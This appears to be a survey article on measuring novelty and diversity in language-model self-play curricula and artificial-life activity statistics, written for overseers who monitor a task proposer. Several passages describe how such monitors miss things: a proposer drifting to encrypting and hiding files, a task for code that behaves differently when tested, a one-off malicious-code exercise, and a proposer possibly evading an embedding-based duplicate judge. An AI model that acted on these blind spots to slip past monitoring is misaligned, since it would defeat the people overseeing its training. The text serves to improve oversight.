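Suppose an overseer describes each programming task by its subject and its operation. Two tasks have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. The distance between them is 1 minus their similarity. The five tasks in the first set are sorting numbers, sorting words, counting numbers, counting words and merging dates.

Four of the ten pairs share one feature and six share none, so the average pairwise distance is (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 1)/10 = 0.8. The eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which give a Vendi score of 3.79. For the spread, each task becomes a vector of length 1 with one coordinate for every subject and operation. The table shows three more sets from the proposer. A set's novelty is the average distance from each of its tasks to the nearest task in any earlier set.

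| Set of five tasks | Novelty | Average pairwise distance | Spread | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: sort numbers, sort words, count numbers, count words, merge dates | – | 0.80 | 0.79 | 3.79 |
| Second: count dates, merge numbers, sort dates, merge words, count numbers | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.97 |
| Third: encrypt files (three versions), hide files (two versions) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.73 |
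| Fourth: the first five tasks again | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 3.79 |

Between the second set and the third, novelty rises from 0.40 to 1.00 while all three measures of diversity fall. An overseer who tracked only diversity would conclude that the curriculum had collapsed, and might not notice that the tasks had also shifted to encrypting and hiding files. The fourth set is as diverse as the first but contains no new tasks.

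The rise in novelty depends on when tasks enter the archive. If each task enters as soon as the proposer writes it, the first encryption task has a novelty of 1, the first hiding task has 0.5, and the three variants of these tasks have 0. The third set then averages 0.3, so novelty falls instead of rising. Comparing task by task is better for noticing repetition, but a move to a new subject is easier to notice when whole sets are compared.

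Averages can also hide rare tasks. If 990 of 1,000 tasks are identical list exercises and the other ten concern ten unrelated new subjects, the Vendi score is 1.08, barely above the minimum of 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds an adjustable order to the score. The standard score has order 1, and lower orders give rare items more weight. At order 0.1, the same 1,000 tasks score 7.3. The paper recommends orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. An overseer looking for the first few dangerous tasks should use a low order or read the most novel tasks from each step.

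### The diversity illusion

R-Diverse, which Li and colleagues built on R-Zero, provides the best evidence that the way questions are represented can reverse whether they appear to be getting more or less varied. R-Zero's penalty for shared wording fell steadily during training, so by that measure the questions were becoming less repetitive. But when Li and colleagues compared the questions by the procedures needed to solve them, repetition rose both within each iteration and across iterations. They also asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of its three nearest predecessors, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

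They call this pattern a "diversity illusion" and attribute it to two faults in the penalty: it covers only the current batch, and it relies on wording, so the same exercise can return in different words.

R-Diverse addresses the first fault by keeping a memory of past questions. A new question loses reward if its similarity to the closest stored question exceeds 0.5, or if its average similarity to all stored questions exceeds 0.25. The penalty is half the first excess plus half the second. If the closest question has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. Since the difficulty reward in R-Diverse is at most 0.5, this penalty removes at least half of it.

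To address the second fault, a small coding model translates each question into a Python function that would solve it. The model moves the numbers into the function's arguments and replaces names such as "apple" or "speed" with x and y, so a question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits becomes much the same code as one about cars and their wheels. An encoder then turns the code into a vector. Novelty search similarly compares how robots behave rather than the genomes that produced them.

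With both changes, GPT-4o's duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53% over the run. The solver also kept improving. The 4-billion-parameter version's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 52.6 after five iterations, while R-Zero's peaked at 49.1 after three and fell back to 42.9. Removing the memory penalty and the replay of old questions that goes with it reduced R-Diverse's final score to 49.6, and removing the comparison by code reduced it to 50.5. Both changes seem to matter, but these two scores are too close to rank them with confidence.

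One of the paper's examples illustrates the first fault better than the second. Three questions ask how many arrangements of the letters in MATHEMATICS keep the vowels apart. Li and colleagues say that these questions have fairly low BLEU scores, but two of them share a run of fourteen words and score about 0.7 out of 1. R-Zero would have missed even exact copies, because the questions appeared in different iterations.

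### Errors in the judge and the translation

The judge's 71% and 84% are probably too high in absolute terms, because GPT-4o is instructed to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt and to count two questions as duplicates if they rely on the same technique. Two quite different problems in number theory could count as duplicates because both use modular arithmetic.

Some of the rise may also come from the growing memory. The judge is given the three earlier questions nearest to each new one, and as the memory grows, these become more similar to the new question even if the proposer hasn't changed. R-Zero's rise of 13 points is therefore weaker evidence of growing repetition than it looks. R-Diverse's fall is more impressive, because the growing memory should have pushed its rate up.

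But the figures for R-Diverse may look better than they should for another reason. The earlier questions shown to the judge are selected by embedding similarity, and R-Diverse's proposer was penalized during training for similarity in an embedding of the code. If the proposer learned to rewrite old exercises in ways that produce unusual code, the judge might never be shown the true duplicates. An overseer could check this by selecting the earlier questions with a different encoder, or by drawing some at random.

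The translation introduces errors of its own. Its instructions are to infer the most likely intended meaning of a flawed question rather than complain about the flaw. In one example, a question asks for a velocity and gives a distance, a time and an irrelevant voltage. The sample answer divides distance by time and leaves out the voltage. This makes the comparison more robust for mathematics, but it also removes oddities that an overseer may be looking for.

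Li and colleagues similarly present two questions about painting houses as the same exercise in different stories. The second requires each of 20 houses to have a "unique" colour from a palette of ten. This is impossible, so the literal answer is zero, but they read the question as a standard colouring problem.

Questions with the same structure can also differ in difficulty. Another of their examples is to find the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The answer, 3, is obvious, but if the divisors are 5, 7 and 11, the answer is 20 and takes some work to find.

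Translating tasks into code discards their subject, which is the most serious loss for safety. A question about mixing paint and one about mixing explosives in the same proportions would produce the same code. This is reasonable for a system meant to teach varied reasoning, but whether a task is dangerous often depends on its subject. An overseer should therefore compare tasks by both procedure and subject. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that code may not work as a representation in fields that are hard to formalize.

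### A second study of R-Zero

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, also found that R-Zero's proposer narrows early. Its Vendi score stopped changing after the second of five iterations. Two other measures stayed flat throughout and did not show the narrowing: Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording within a set, and a novelty rate, the share of questions whose cosine distance from every question in earlier iterations exceeds 0.3.

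The Vendi score and the novelty rate used the same text embedding, so their disagreement can't come from the representation. The novelty rate also reduces each question to a yes or no. If a question's nearest neighbour moves from 0.9 away to 0.4 away, the question still counts as novel, so an overseer should keep the distances themselves.

Both studies used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, but repetition across iterations rose in one study and the novelty rate stayed flat in the other. The training differed somewhat, since Dineen and colleagues trained the solver on the proposer's own answers rather than on the majority vote. Much of the difference in results probably arises because Dineen and colleagues embedded the text of the questions, whereas Li and colleagues embedded solution code.

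Dineen and colleagues try to prevent the narrowing by blocking a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch. Blocking a quarter of it raised the Vendi score by about 15. To check whether the extra variety was just nonsense, they had GPT-4.1-mini mark which questions were well posed and which had correct answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap in Vendi score with and without blocking was 11.4 among well-posed questions and 7.1 among those with correct answers. Part of the gain may therefore have come from flawed questions, but it is hard to tell how much, because smaller subsets tend to have lower scores anyway. For the larger model, the gap among questions with correct answers was only 2.8, and even that may be an overestimate, because the set from the modified system was twice as large.

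Choosing between two good encoders may matter less than deciding whether to encode the wording, the subject or the procedure. When Dineen and colleagues replaced their text encoder with another, the modified system still came out as more diverse. In ASAL, Kumar and colleagues found only a slight difference when they replaced CLIP with another image model, but comparing raw pixels did clearly worse at finding variety that people would recognize.

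### Tasks that need a new concept

The features of subject and operation worked for the examples so far because every task fitted them. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of novelty by how much of an observer's description has to change. Exploratory novelty fits the existing description, like a simulated creature with longer limbs than any before. Expansive novelty requires a new entry in the description but no new concept, like the first creature to walk in a world where others slither. Transformational novelty requires a new concept, like the first creature to fly in a world where others move on the ground.

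In the worked example, merging numbers is exploratory, since both "merge" and "numbers" were already on the list, and it has a novelty of 0.5. Encrypting files is expansive, because it adds a new operation and a new subject, and it has a novelty of 1. Now suppose the proposer asks for a program that sorts numbers correctly except when someone is testing it. This task is transformational, because it depends on whether someone is testing the program, which is neither a subject nor an operation. The overseer's scheme records it as "sort numbers" and gives it a novelty of 0.

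Taylor stresses that the category depends on the description the observer starts with. An overseer who had listed "behaviour under testing" as a feature would class the sorting task as only exploratory. Taylor also suggests judging novelty against the initial description rather than the current one, so that later tasks of a transformational kind are still labelled transformational. Like a fixed reference for drift, this has the advantage that a concept still counts as new after the proposer has used it once.

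A learned embedding has many more features than this scheme, but it still gives every text a vector, even one that involves a concept the embedding doesn't represent. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) divides an embedding space into regions and rewards the proposer for covering more of them over time. If the regions stay fixed, a task that fits none of them still goes into one, and the coverage figures would show it as one more task in a familiar region.

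Research on image recognition and anomaly detection has found related problems. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, explain that existing methods detect novelty by the absence of familiar features, and argue that training discards information that would help separate known from unknown classes. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features are poorly captured by the pre-trained encoding. These results apply to self-made tasks only by analogy. A general text encoder is trained on text about far more subjects than an image classifier has classes, so most concepts that are new to a curriculum won't be new to the encoder. The risk of missing new concepts is greatest for those the model invents during training.

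An overseer who switches to a newer encoder during a run has to re-encode all the earlier tasks, because vectors from different encoders are not comparable. This is easy if the record contains the original text. A task that looked ordinary under the old encoder but looks unusual under the new one may involve something the old one couldn't represent.

### Random tasks

The opposite problem is a task that is entirely new but uninteresting. Suppose an overseer compares tasks by how many ten-character sequences they share, and the proposer writes only long random strings for the solver to copy. Two such strings almost never share a sequence of that length, so novelty stays near its maximum throughout the run, and the Vendi score of n tasks is close to n. No sensible curriculum would score higher, even though the solver learns nothing after the first few tasks.

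Lehman and Stanley considered a similar worry, that a search for novelty might wander endlessly, and answered that most practical domains limit what can happen. A walking robot can move in only so many ways, and if the algorithm describes a robot by where it ends up, many different control programs count as the same behaviour. This argument is weaker for a language model, which can write almost anything. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

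A better representation can recognize tasks that differ only in their strings. R-Diverse's translation would probably move each string into the function's arguments, leaving the same code every time. But the proposer could write random programs instead. By chaining ten operations, each picked from a list of twenty, it can produce about ten trillion programs. Many of these are different procedures, so comparing their code would not group them together, even though a person would regard them all as the same tedious exercise. Absolute Zero could even reward them, because Python can compute the output and a long enough chain makes the solver fail most of the time.

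Creativity research deals with this by requiring value as well as novelty. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes these two requirements as a standard definition of creativity and notes that what counts as valuable depends on who is judging. The paper also finds no agreed quantitative measure of open-endedness. Self-play uses the solver's success rate in place of value, and the random programs would pass that test.

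This matters for an overseer who uses novelty to decide what to read. If one in twenty of the 96,000 proposals in a run were a random program, 4,800 random programs could rank above the first task the overseer needed to see.

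## Evolutionary activity statistics and the tasks that last

Most mutations in an evolving system, like most random programs, produce something new but useless. In the early 1990s, the artificial-life researchers Mark Bedau and Norman Packard suggested judging innovations by whether they last. A useless innovation usually disappears, so one that stays in use for a long time has probably made a difference. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) turned this idea into evolutionary activity statistics and used them to compare a simulated ecology with the fossil record.

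### Counting how long components last

The statistics count components. A component can be a gene, a whole genotype or a taxonomic family, as long as an observer can tell when it appears and disappears. Each component i has an activity counter, aᵢ(t), which goes up by one at every time step in which the component exists. In this simplest version, activity is just age. Three statistics summarize the counters of the components present at time t:

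- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present.
- Mean cumulative activity is the sum of their counters divided by D(t).
- New activity is the sum of the counters that lie between two limits, a₀ and a₁, divided by D(t). The band should pick out components that have lasted long enough to matter but have only recently done so.

Suppose the components are clusters of similar tasks, and five clusters are present with ages 1, 2, 5, 9 and 13. Diversity is 5 and mean activity is 30/5 = 6. If the band for new activity runs from 5 to 9, new activity is (5 + 9)/5 = 2.8.

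If the two youngest clusters disappear at the next step and the others survive, the ages become 6, 10 and 14. Mean activity rises from 6 to 10, even though the only change to the curriculum is the loss of two kinds of task. An overseer therefore has to read mean activity together with diversity.

### The neutral shadow

Some components last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues ran a neutral shadow alongside each simulation. Whenever a creature is born or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduces or dies too. The mutation rate is the same in both populations. The shadow creatures have genotypes but cannot eat, fight or trade, so how long a genotype lasts in the shadow depends only on chance.

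Subtracting the shadow's activity from the real run's leaves the activity that chance does not explain. Bedau and colleagues also use the shadow to set the band for new activity. They plot how often each level of activity occurs in the two runs, find where the curves cross, and place a narrow band around that point. In one run the curves crossed at 210,000 time steps, and the band went from 170,000 to 250,000. This threshold is lenient because activity at the crossing point is as likely to come from the shadow as from the real run, so many components in the band could have lasted by luck.

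The long-term behaviour of the three statistics determines a system's class. The first three rows of the table are the original classes, and the last two were added later.

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | bounded | zero | zero | any neutral shadow |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo, at some settings |
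| Unbounded, through diversity | unbounded | positive | bounded | fossil families |
| Uncreative | bounded | zero | unbounded | a fixed set of species that never dies out |
| Unbounded, through persistence | bounded | positive | unbounded | Geb |

A statistic is unbounded if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time, and positive if its average over time does not fall to zero. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would eventually pass any ceiling.

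Both definitions refer to an infinitely long run. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) note that in practice researchers seem to judge by eye whether a line on a graph is levelling off. They recommend fitting several mathematical models to the data and classifying the system by the limit of the one that fits best. For a training run of 500 steps, even the best-fitting curve may be a poor predictor of what would happen at step 5,000.

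### Echo and the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to Echo, a model that John Holland built to study how natural selection creates complex structures. Echo's agents gather resources, and they fight, trade or mate depending on whether certain strings in their chromosomes match. An agent reproduces once it has gathered enough resources to copy its chromosome.

When the mutation rate was close to zero, only one genotype existed at a time. Its age rose by one at each step, as did the age of the shadow's only genotype, so the difference was zero. When the rate was very high, nearly every creature had its own genotype and no genotype lasted. Echo showed no adaptive activity at either extreme. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interactions and a fairly high tax on resources, new and mean activity were well above the shadow's. However, diversity levelled off at every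 setting, so Echo never reached the unbounded class.

Bedau and colleagues used two fossil databases, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, the number of families tended to rise despite mass extinctions, new families kept establishing themselves, and the mean age of families stayed within limits. Bedau and colleagues therefore placed life on Earth in the unbounded class, and they suspected that no existing artificial system belonged there.

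Echo and the fossil record are not fully comparable. The components are genotypes in Echo but families in the fossil record, and the fossil data have no neutral shadow model. Bedau and colleagues instead assume that any family successful enough to leave fossils had already shown its adaptive value. They also acknowledge that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

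Standish (2000), in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, points out that geography could explain much of the rest. By his rough calculation, splitting one supercontinent into six isolated continents would multiply the number of species by about 3.5, even if evolution worked the same way. Similarly, if a developer doubled the number of proposals per step halfway through a run, the number of task clusters would probably rise even if the proposer stayed the same.

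### The MODES toolbox

To build a shadow, researchers have to find every point where selection acts and replace it with chance. Dolson and colleagues consider this hard in many systems, so their toolbox, MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems), uses a persistence filter instead. Each organism alive at a given moment gets a label, which its offspring inherit. After t generations, only components whose labels are still present count as survivors.

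In a population of N asexual organisms without selection, the descendants of a single organism typically take about 2N generations to replace all the others, so a filter with a much shorter t lets many components through by luck. Dolson and colleagues mostly set t equal to the population size, reasoning that selection speeds up the replacement.

The toolbox applies four measures to the survivors:

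- Change is the number of survivors that were not survivors at the previous measurement.
- Novelty is the number that have never been survivors before.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any survivor's genome. A site is informative if removing it, or replacing it with something inert, lowers fitness.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the survivors, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share belonging to each component.

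Suppose that tasks on lists, strings and dates survived at the last measurement, and that tasks on lists, dates, arithmetic and network code survive now. If arithmetic had also survived at an earlier measurement, change is 2 (arithmetic and network code) and novelty is 1 (network code). If the four current kinds of task have equal shares, ecology is 2 bits. If network code takes 70% and the others 10% each, ecology falls to 1.36 bits.

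Comparing change with novelty would help an overseer recognize a cycle, which may not show up in the distance from the start. If the cycle is slow enough for each kind of task to pass the filter, change stays positive while novelty falls to zero.

Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on two well-understood systems. In one, an NK landscape, an organism is a string of N bits, and each bit's contribution to fitness depends on K of its neighbours. With 20 bits, K = 3 and a population of 200, change fell almost to zero as the population settled on a peak. Penalizing organisms for resembling each other kept change high and was the only treatment that raised ecology. It did not raise novelty at the end of the run, presumably because the population was cycling through genotypes it had already found. Complexity stopped at 20, the length of the string.

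The other system was Avida, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space. When the programs could only copy themselves, complexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off as the programs became more efficient. When they could also gain processor time by computing logic functions, complexity kept rising.

These results match what researchers would have expected, which is a reasonable but undemanding check of the measures. Nobody has yet used them to discover something surprising about a system that nobody understood. One NK result is also a warning. By the end, only the populations with a high mutation rate were still reliably producing novelty, and Dolson and colleagues explain that new lineages were surviving by chance for long enough to pass the filter. A proposer that samples its tasks very randomly might likewise steadily produce "surviving" novelty that the reward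 did not favour.

### A recent alternative for Boolean networks

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, propose a measure that needs neither components nor a shadow. A random Boolean network is a set of on-off switches, each with a randomly chosen rule for responding to some of the others. An undisturbed network ends up repeating a cycle of states. Their measure records each episode in which the system enters a cycle during T steps:

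Ω(T) = (1/T²) × Σ dⱼKⱼ,

where Kⱼ is the length of the cycle in episode j and dⱼ is the time the system spends there. López-Díaz and colleagues intend Ω to reward systems that keep finding new lasting cycles, but the formula doesn't seem to do this. A system that spends 100 steps in one cycle of length 5 scores 0.05. A system that spends ten steps in each of ten different cycles of length 5 also scores 0.05. The score depends on how long the cycles are and not on how many there are.

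Ω would also be a poor monitor for self-play, because a curriculum that never returned to an earlier state would score zero, and an overseer may most need to notice that kind of curriculum. López-Díaz and colleagues fairly criticize activity statistics because someone has to choose the components in advance and because a component can change its function while keeping its identity. But their claim that some MODES measures make sense only in Avida goes further than the evidence supports, since Dolson and colleagues also computed all four MODES measures on NK landscapes.

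### A proposal for curricula

Applying activity statistics to a language model's curriculum is an untested proposal, but it has some precedent outside biology. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) ask whether the test could detect different patterns in human culture. They point to patent records, in which Bedau has traced long lines of inventions that build on each other. Patents, like training tasks, are texts that people can group and date.

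The components would be clusters of similar tasks. A simple rule is to assign each new task to the nearest existing cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise to start a new cluster. If the clusters are too narrow, every task becomes its own component and nothing lasts, as in Echo at a high mutation rate. If they are too broad, a few clusters last the whole run whatever the proposer does. As with measures of diversity, the result also depends on whether the overseer compares tasks by wording, subject or procedure.

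Survival is harder to define. Absolute Zero adds every valid task to its buffer, so if it never removes any, no task dies in the ordinary sense. Appearing in a prompt is too weak a test of having offspring. The prompt for each deduction or abduction proposal includes six stored tasks, and the proposal adds at most one new task. If the six are drawn uniformly at random, a task from step 50 will appear in about four prompts by step 100 and will have less than a 2% chance of appearing in none, so a persistence filter based on this test would let almost every task through. A stricter rule could count only the stored task most similar to the new one as its parent. If that parent were effectively random, about half of the tasks from step 50 would have no offspring by step 100.

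It seems simpler to say that a cluster survives if the proposer is still writing valid tasks in it. A single step is too short to judge this. With 192 proposals per step, a cluster that makes up 0.5% of the task distribution would be missing from about 38% of steps by chance, but almost never from a window of ten steps. An overseer interested in the curriculum rather than the proposals could also require that the solver trained on at least one task from the cluster.

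The shadow would be a second training run with the proposer's rewards shuffled. At each step, the developer would assign the real run's rewards at random to the shadow's valid proposals of the same type. Standish did something similar in Ecolab, a mathematical model of an evolving ecology, where he updated the shadow populations with a random permutation of the real updates. The shadow proposer would receive the same mixture of high and low rewards as the real one, but writing a good task would not make a high reward more likely.

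Everything else would stay the same, including the buffer, the Python checks and the solver's training. If a cluster lasted much longer in the real run than in the shadow, the proposer's reward would be the cause. If it lasted equally long in both, the cause might be the base model's tendencies or the starting examples. Zhao and colleagues nearly ran such a shadow when they prompted Absolute Zero's proposer without training it, but they compared benchmark scores, not which tasks lasted.

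A full shadow would nearly double the compute needed for training. Copying the rewards from the real run would save up to 768,000 solver attempts in a 500-step run, but the shadow would still need its own task generation and solver training. One shadow also gives only one example of the results chance can produce, and running five would bring the total compute to nearly six times that of the original run.

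A shadow that left out the language model and generated only cluster labels would need much less compute and could run on a laptop. For every task in the real run, it would either copy the label of a randomly chosen earlier task or, at the rate seen in the real run, start a new cluster. This is closer to what Bedau and colleagues did, since their shadow creatures had no behaviour. But a model that tends to write list exercises would keep its list cluster alive longer than random copying would, so the overseer could mistake that tendency for an effect of the reward.

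The classes would also need some care, because the number of proposals in a window limits the number of clusters. Diversity is therefore bounded, and a curriculum could be classed as unbounded only through persistence. If a proposer kept returning to the same few clusters and the shadow did not, the run would be classed as uncreative. But if the shadow collapsed too, subtracting it would leave nothing, and a badly collapsed curriculum would be classed as having no adaptive activity.

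### Maley's toy models

Carlo Maley responded to the suspicion that no artificial system was unbounded by trying to build one that was. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999) describes four very simple "Urmodels", each consisting of 32-bit strings that spread over a grid of 256 by 256 cells. In Urmodel 1, the strings mutate and spread into empty cells without competing. Diversity grows steadily, but the strings last exactly as long as those in the neutral shadow. Without that comparison, the growth in diversity would have made the model look impressive.

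In Urmodel 3, each cell also holds a fixed "host" string, and the evolving strings are parasites. A parasite's fitness is the number of its bits that match the host's. When a parasite reproduces into a neighbouring cell, its offspring replaces the resident parasite if the offspring matches the host at least as well. If the host has never had a parasite, the offspring has a one-in-ten chance of invading it. The run starts with one parasite that matches none of its host's bits and stops when half the grid is full.

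In Urmodel 3, diversity and mean activity both rise throughout the run, and new activity is positive and rising, so Maley calls it the first known artificial system with unbounded evolutionary activity. But its new activity stays below the shadow's for the whole run. Because the shadow's new activity is falling, Maley extrapolates to a point where the two would cross, and sees nothing to prevent it. Channon (2006) rejects the claim in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, finding no reason to expect a crossing.

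Channon also objects that Maley examined only the early growth of the models. A grid of 65,536 cells cannot hold an ever-increasing number of strings, so diversity is bounded under the original definition. Maley answers that the diversity of life on Earth is bounded too, if only because the planet has a finite number of molecules, and that the fair comparison is between systems that are still growing. This seems reasonable, but it makes the test much easier to pass. Maley suggests that many artificial-life models would pass if researchers looked only at their growth phase, and a 500-step training run may fall entirely within that phase.

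Maley doesn't think Urmodel 3 is open-ended in any interesting sense. It matches strings to a fixed pattern that someone supplied in advance, and nothing it produces would surprise anyone. He concludes that the statistics leave something out, probably complexity. Because of the extrapolation, the result is weaker than a clean counterexample, but it is a good reason not to treat a high class as evidence that a curriculum is doing anything worthwhile.

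### When success shortens a task's life

The result from Urmodel 4 matters more for self-play. Its hosts also evolve, and a parasite that spreads successfully puts pressure on them to escape it. Successful strings therefore die out quickly, and mean activity falls below the shadow's. Maley points out that age is a poor sign of usefulness when selection keeps replacing the successful strings.

Self-play is designed to move away from tasks that the solver has mastered. Suppose the solver succeeds on 25% of the tasks in a cluster. Under Absolute Zero's rule, with eight attempts per task, the proposer's average reward is 0.65. With practice, the solver's success rate might rise to 90%, which would cut the average reward to 0.10 and favour other tasks. A cluster that the solver learned a lot from might therefore last for 20 steps, while the same cluster in a shadow with shuffled rewards might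 last for 100. A healthy curriculum would then have less activity than its shadow, and the statistics would suggest that the reward had no effect.

Maley's remedy is to count components that spread unusually fast while they are still young:

new activity = the number of components with pᵢ(t) > p₀ and aᵢ(t) < k₀.

Here pᵢ(t) is the number of copies of component i, and comparison with a shadow sets the limits p₀ and k₀. For example, if no cluster in the shadow exceeds 30 tasks per step within five steps of its first appearance, an overseer could look for clusters in the real run that do. Maley proposed this measure but did not test it. For self-play, it is probably a better starting point than age, because it would detect a sudden move to a new kind of task within a few steps and would not depend on how long the tasks remained useful.

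### Geb and the test it passed

Geb is a simulated world of up to 400 agents, each with a neural network that grows according to rules in its genome. The agents can turn, move, reproduce with the agent in front of them or kill it. No outside fitness function determines which agents survive. *Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to reach the unbounded class.

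The components were the parts of the growth rules that the agents actually used. Channon had first treated whole rules as components, but harmless mutations kept turning one into another, much as rewording could keep moving a training task into a new cluster. In a typical run of six million time steps, mean activity rose far above the shadow's and new activity stayed positive. Seventeen of the 20 runs gave similar results.

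After Geb passed the test, Channon found two faults in the test itself. The shadow starts out identical to the real run but drifts away from it, so after millions of steps it no longer shows what chance would do to the real population. Mean activity is also too sensitive to a single permanent component. If five clusters have ages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500, the mean is 102 and the median is 3, although most of the clusters are new. When Channon switched to the median, it rose in both Geb and its shadow, and the difference between them did not clearly keep growing. He considered the result encouraging but not conclusive.

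In the revised test described in the 2006 paper, Channon reset the shadow to match the real population after every thousand steps, so the shadow never had time to drift far. He also compared each component with chance separately, using a counter that goes up by one if the component survives to the next check in the real run but not in the shadow, goes down by one in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same.

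For a component with no adaptive value, rises and falls are equally likely. Channon therefore took the most negative counter in a run, reversed its sign, and treated only components above that level as adaptive. Geb passed again in 15 of 20 runs, this time on the median as well. In the other five, the population effectively died out or its only species stopped reproducing.

Dolson and colleagues regard the median as a drastic improvement but note that it can still mislead. If just over half of the components last forever, the median age rises indefinitely, no matter how short-lived the rest are. For example, components with ages of 1, 2, 498, 499 and 500 have a median age of 498.

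Resetting would suit self-play well, because developers already save checkpoints. An overseer could copy the model and buffer every 50 steps, train the copy for ten steps with shuffled rewards, and compare it with the real run over the same ten steps. This would add about 100 steps to a run of 500, or a fifth of the cost. Few clusters would vanish completely in ten steps, so the comparison should probably use each cluster's share of the tasks instead of its presence. If a cluster grew to 12% in the real run and 9% in the copy, its counter would go up by three points. (Channon makes a similar point about Geb, where more frequent resets would require a counter that responds to the number of copies.)

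Channon reports that as the agents' networks in Geb grow more complex, it becomes impossible in practice to understand new behaviours or even identify them. This should worry an overseer more than it worried artificial-life researchers, because the statistics can indicate that adaptations are accumulating when nobody can say what they are.

### How defenders answer the critics

Attempts to fool the statistics have not always worked. Stout and Spector (2005) tried to build systems that were intuitively unlifelike but would still reach the unbounded class, and they failed. According to Channon, they found that simple fitness functions tend to favour either innovation or persistence at the expense of the other. To achieve both, a system needs conditions that keep changing without making earlier adaptations useless. Their failure suggests that the revised test is hard to pass by accident, although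 a few failed attempts cannot rule out that a trivial system would pass.

Others have made the same complaint about definitions of open-endedness in general. A 2019 paper by Hintze presented a simple system as meeting every proposed requirement and urged researchers to concentrate on defining complexity and diversity. Taylor (2020) responds to that paper in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. Channon (2024), in *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, has since called faster growth in complexity the grand challenge for the field. Dolson and colleagues also accept that a system can reach the top class without being what researchers had in mind, and prefer to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree.

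*On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) raises the deeper objection that a system that keeps inventing new kinds of things will eventually move outside any model of its behaviour, and outside any measure based on that model. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues instead that measurement is possible and important.

Bedau and colleagues anticipated this objection, which they call the "emergence" problem. They answer that important innovations usually show up at several levels. For example, a count of cell types would have jumped when multicellular life appeared, even though it does not count organisms. This is plausible for large changes in biology but less reassuring for an overseer, because a task that asks for a program that sorts correctly except during testing could join the sorting cluster and leave every statistic unchanged.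 An overseer who also clustered the solver's answers would be more likely to notice, because code that checks whether it is being tested would look different from ordinary sorting code.

### A dangerous task that appears once

Suppose the proposer writes a single exercise in disguising malicious code at step 200, and it starts a new cluster. If the five clusters from the first example were present, diversity rises from 5 to 6 and mean activity falls from 6 to about 5.2. Both changes soon reverse. The new cluster's counter never exceeds 1, so the cluster never enters the band for new activity. It affects that statistic only by raising diversity, which briefly lowers new activity from 2.8 to about 2.3. Channon discards components that appear in one snapshot but not the one before, and the persistence filter in MODES would drop the cluster too.

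The statistics are working as intended here, because they exist to separate lasting innovations from the many short-lived ones. But a task can be dangerous however briefly its type lasts, and rare dangerous tasks are a difficult problem for any monitor. The task may also still be in Absolute Zero's buffer. If it stays there and the draws are uniform, it will appear in about five more prompts by step 500, and any of them could bring the cluster back.

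If the cluster persists, a statistic based on age will detect it late. With a threshold of 50 steps, the proposer will write another 9,600 tasks before the cluster counts as new activity, and the solver may train on many of them. An overseer would do better to have someone read a few tasks from every new cluster as soon as it appears, and then use persistence to find out which clusters the reward is sustaining.

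## Open-endedness as what an observer can and cannot predict

Evolutionary activity statistics require someone to decide what to count, and they detect new kinds of task late. An overseer could instead measure how well an observer who has read the tasks so far can predict later ones. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses this idea to define open-endedness. In an open-ended system, later products become harder to predict from any fixed amount of history, but a longer history makes them easier to predict.

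### The two conditions

A system produces a numbered sequence of artifacts. In self-play, an artifact could be a single task or all the tasks from one step. An observer uses a statistical model, trained on the first t artifacts, to predict artifact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures the error of that prediction, and E denotes expected value.

Observer-based novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

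Observer learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In the first condition, the observer stops reading at t, and for every later artifact there is a still later one that is harder to predict. In the second, the artifact stays the same and the observer reads more history before predicting it. Neither condition refers to the distance between artifacts. The rise in loss can be tiny, since losses of 1.9, 1.99, 1.999 and so on would satisfy observer-based novelty forever.

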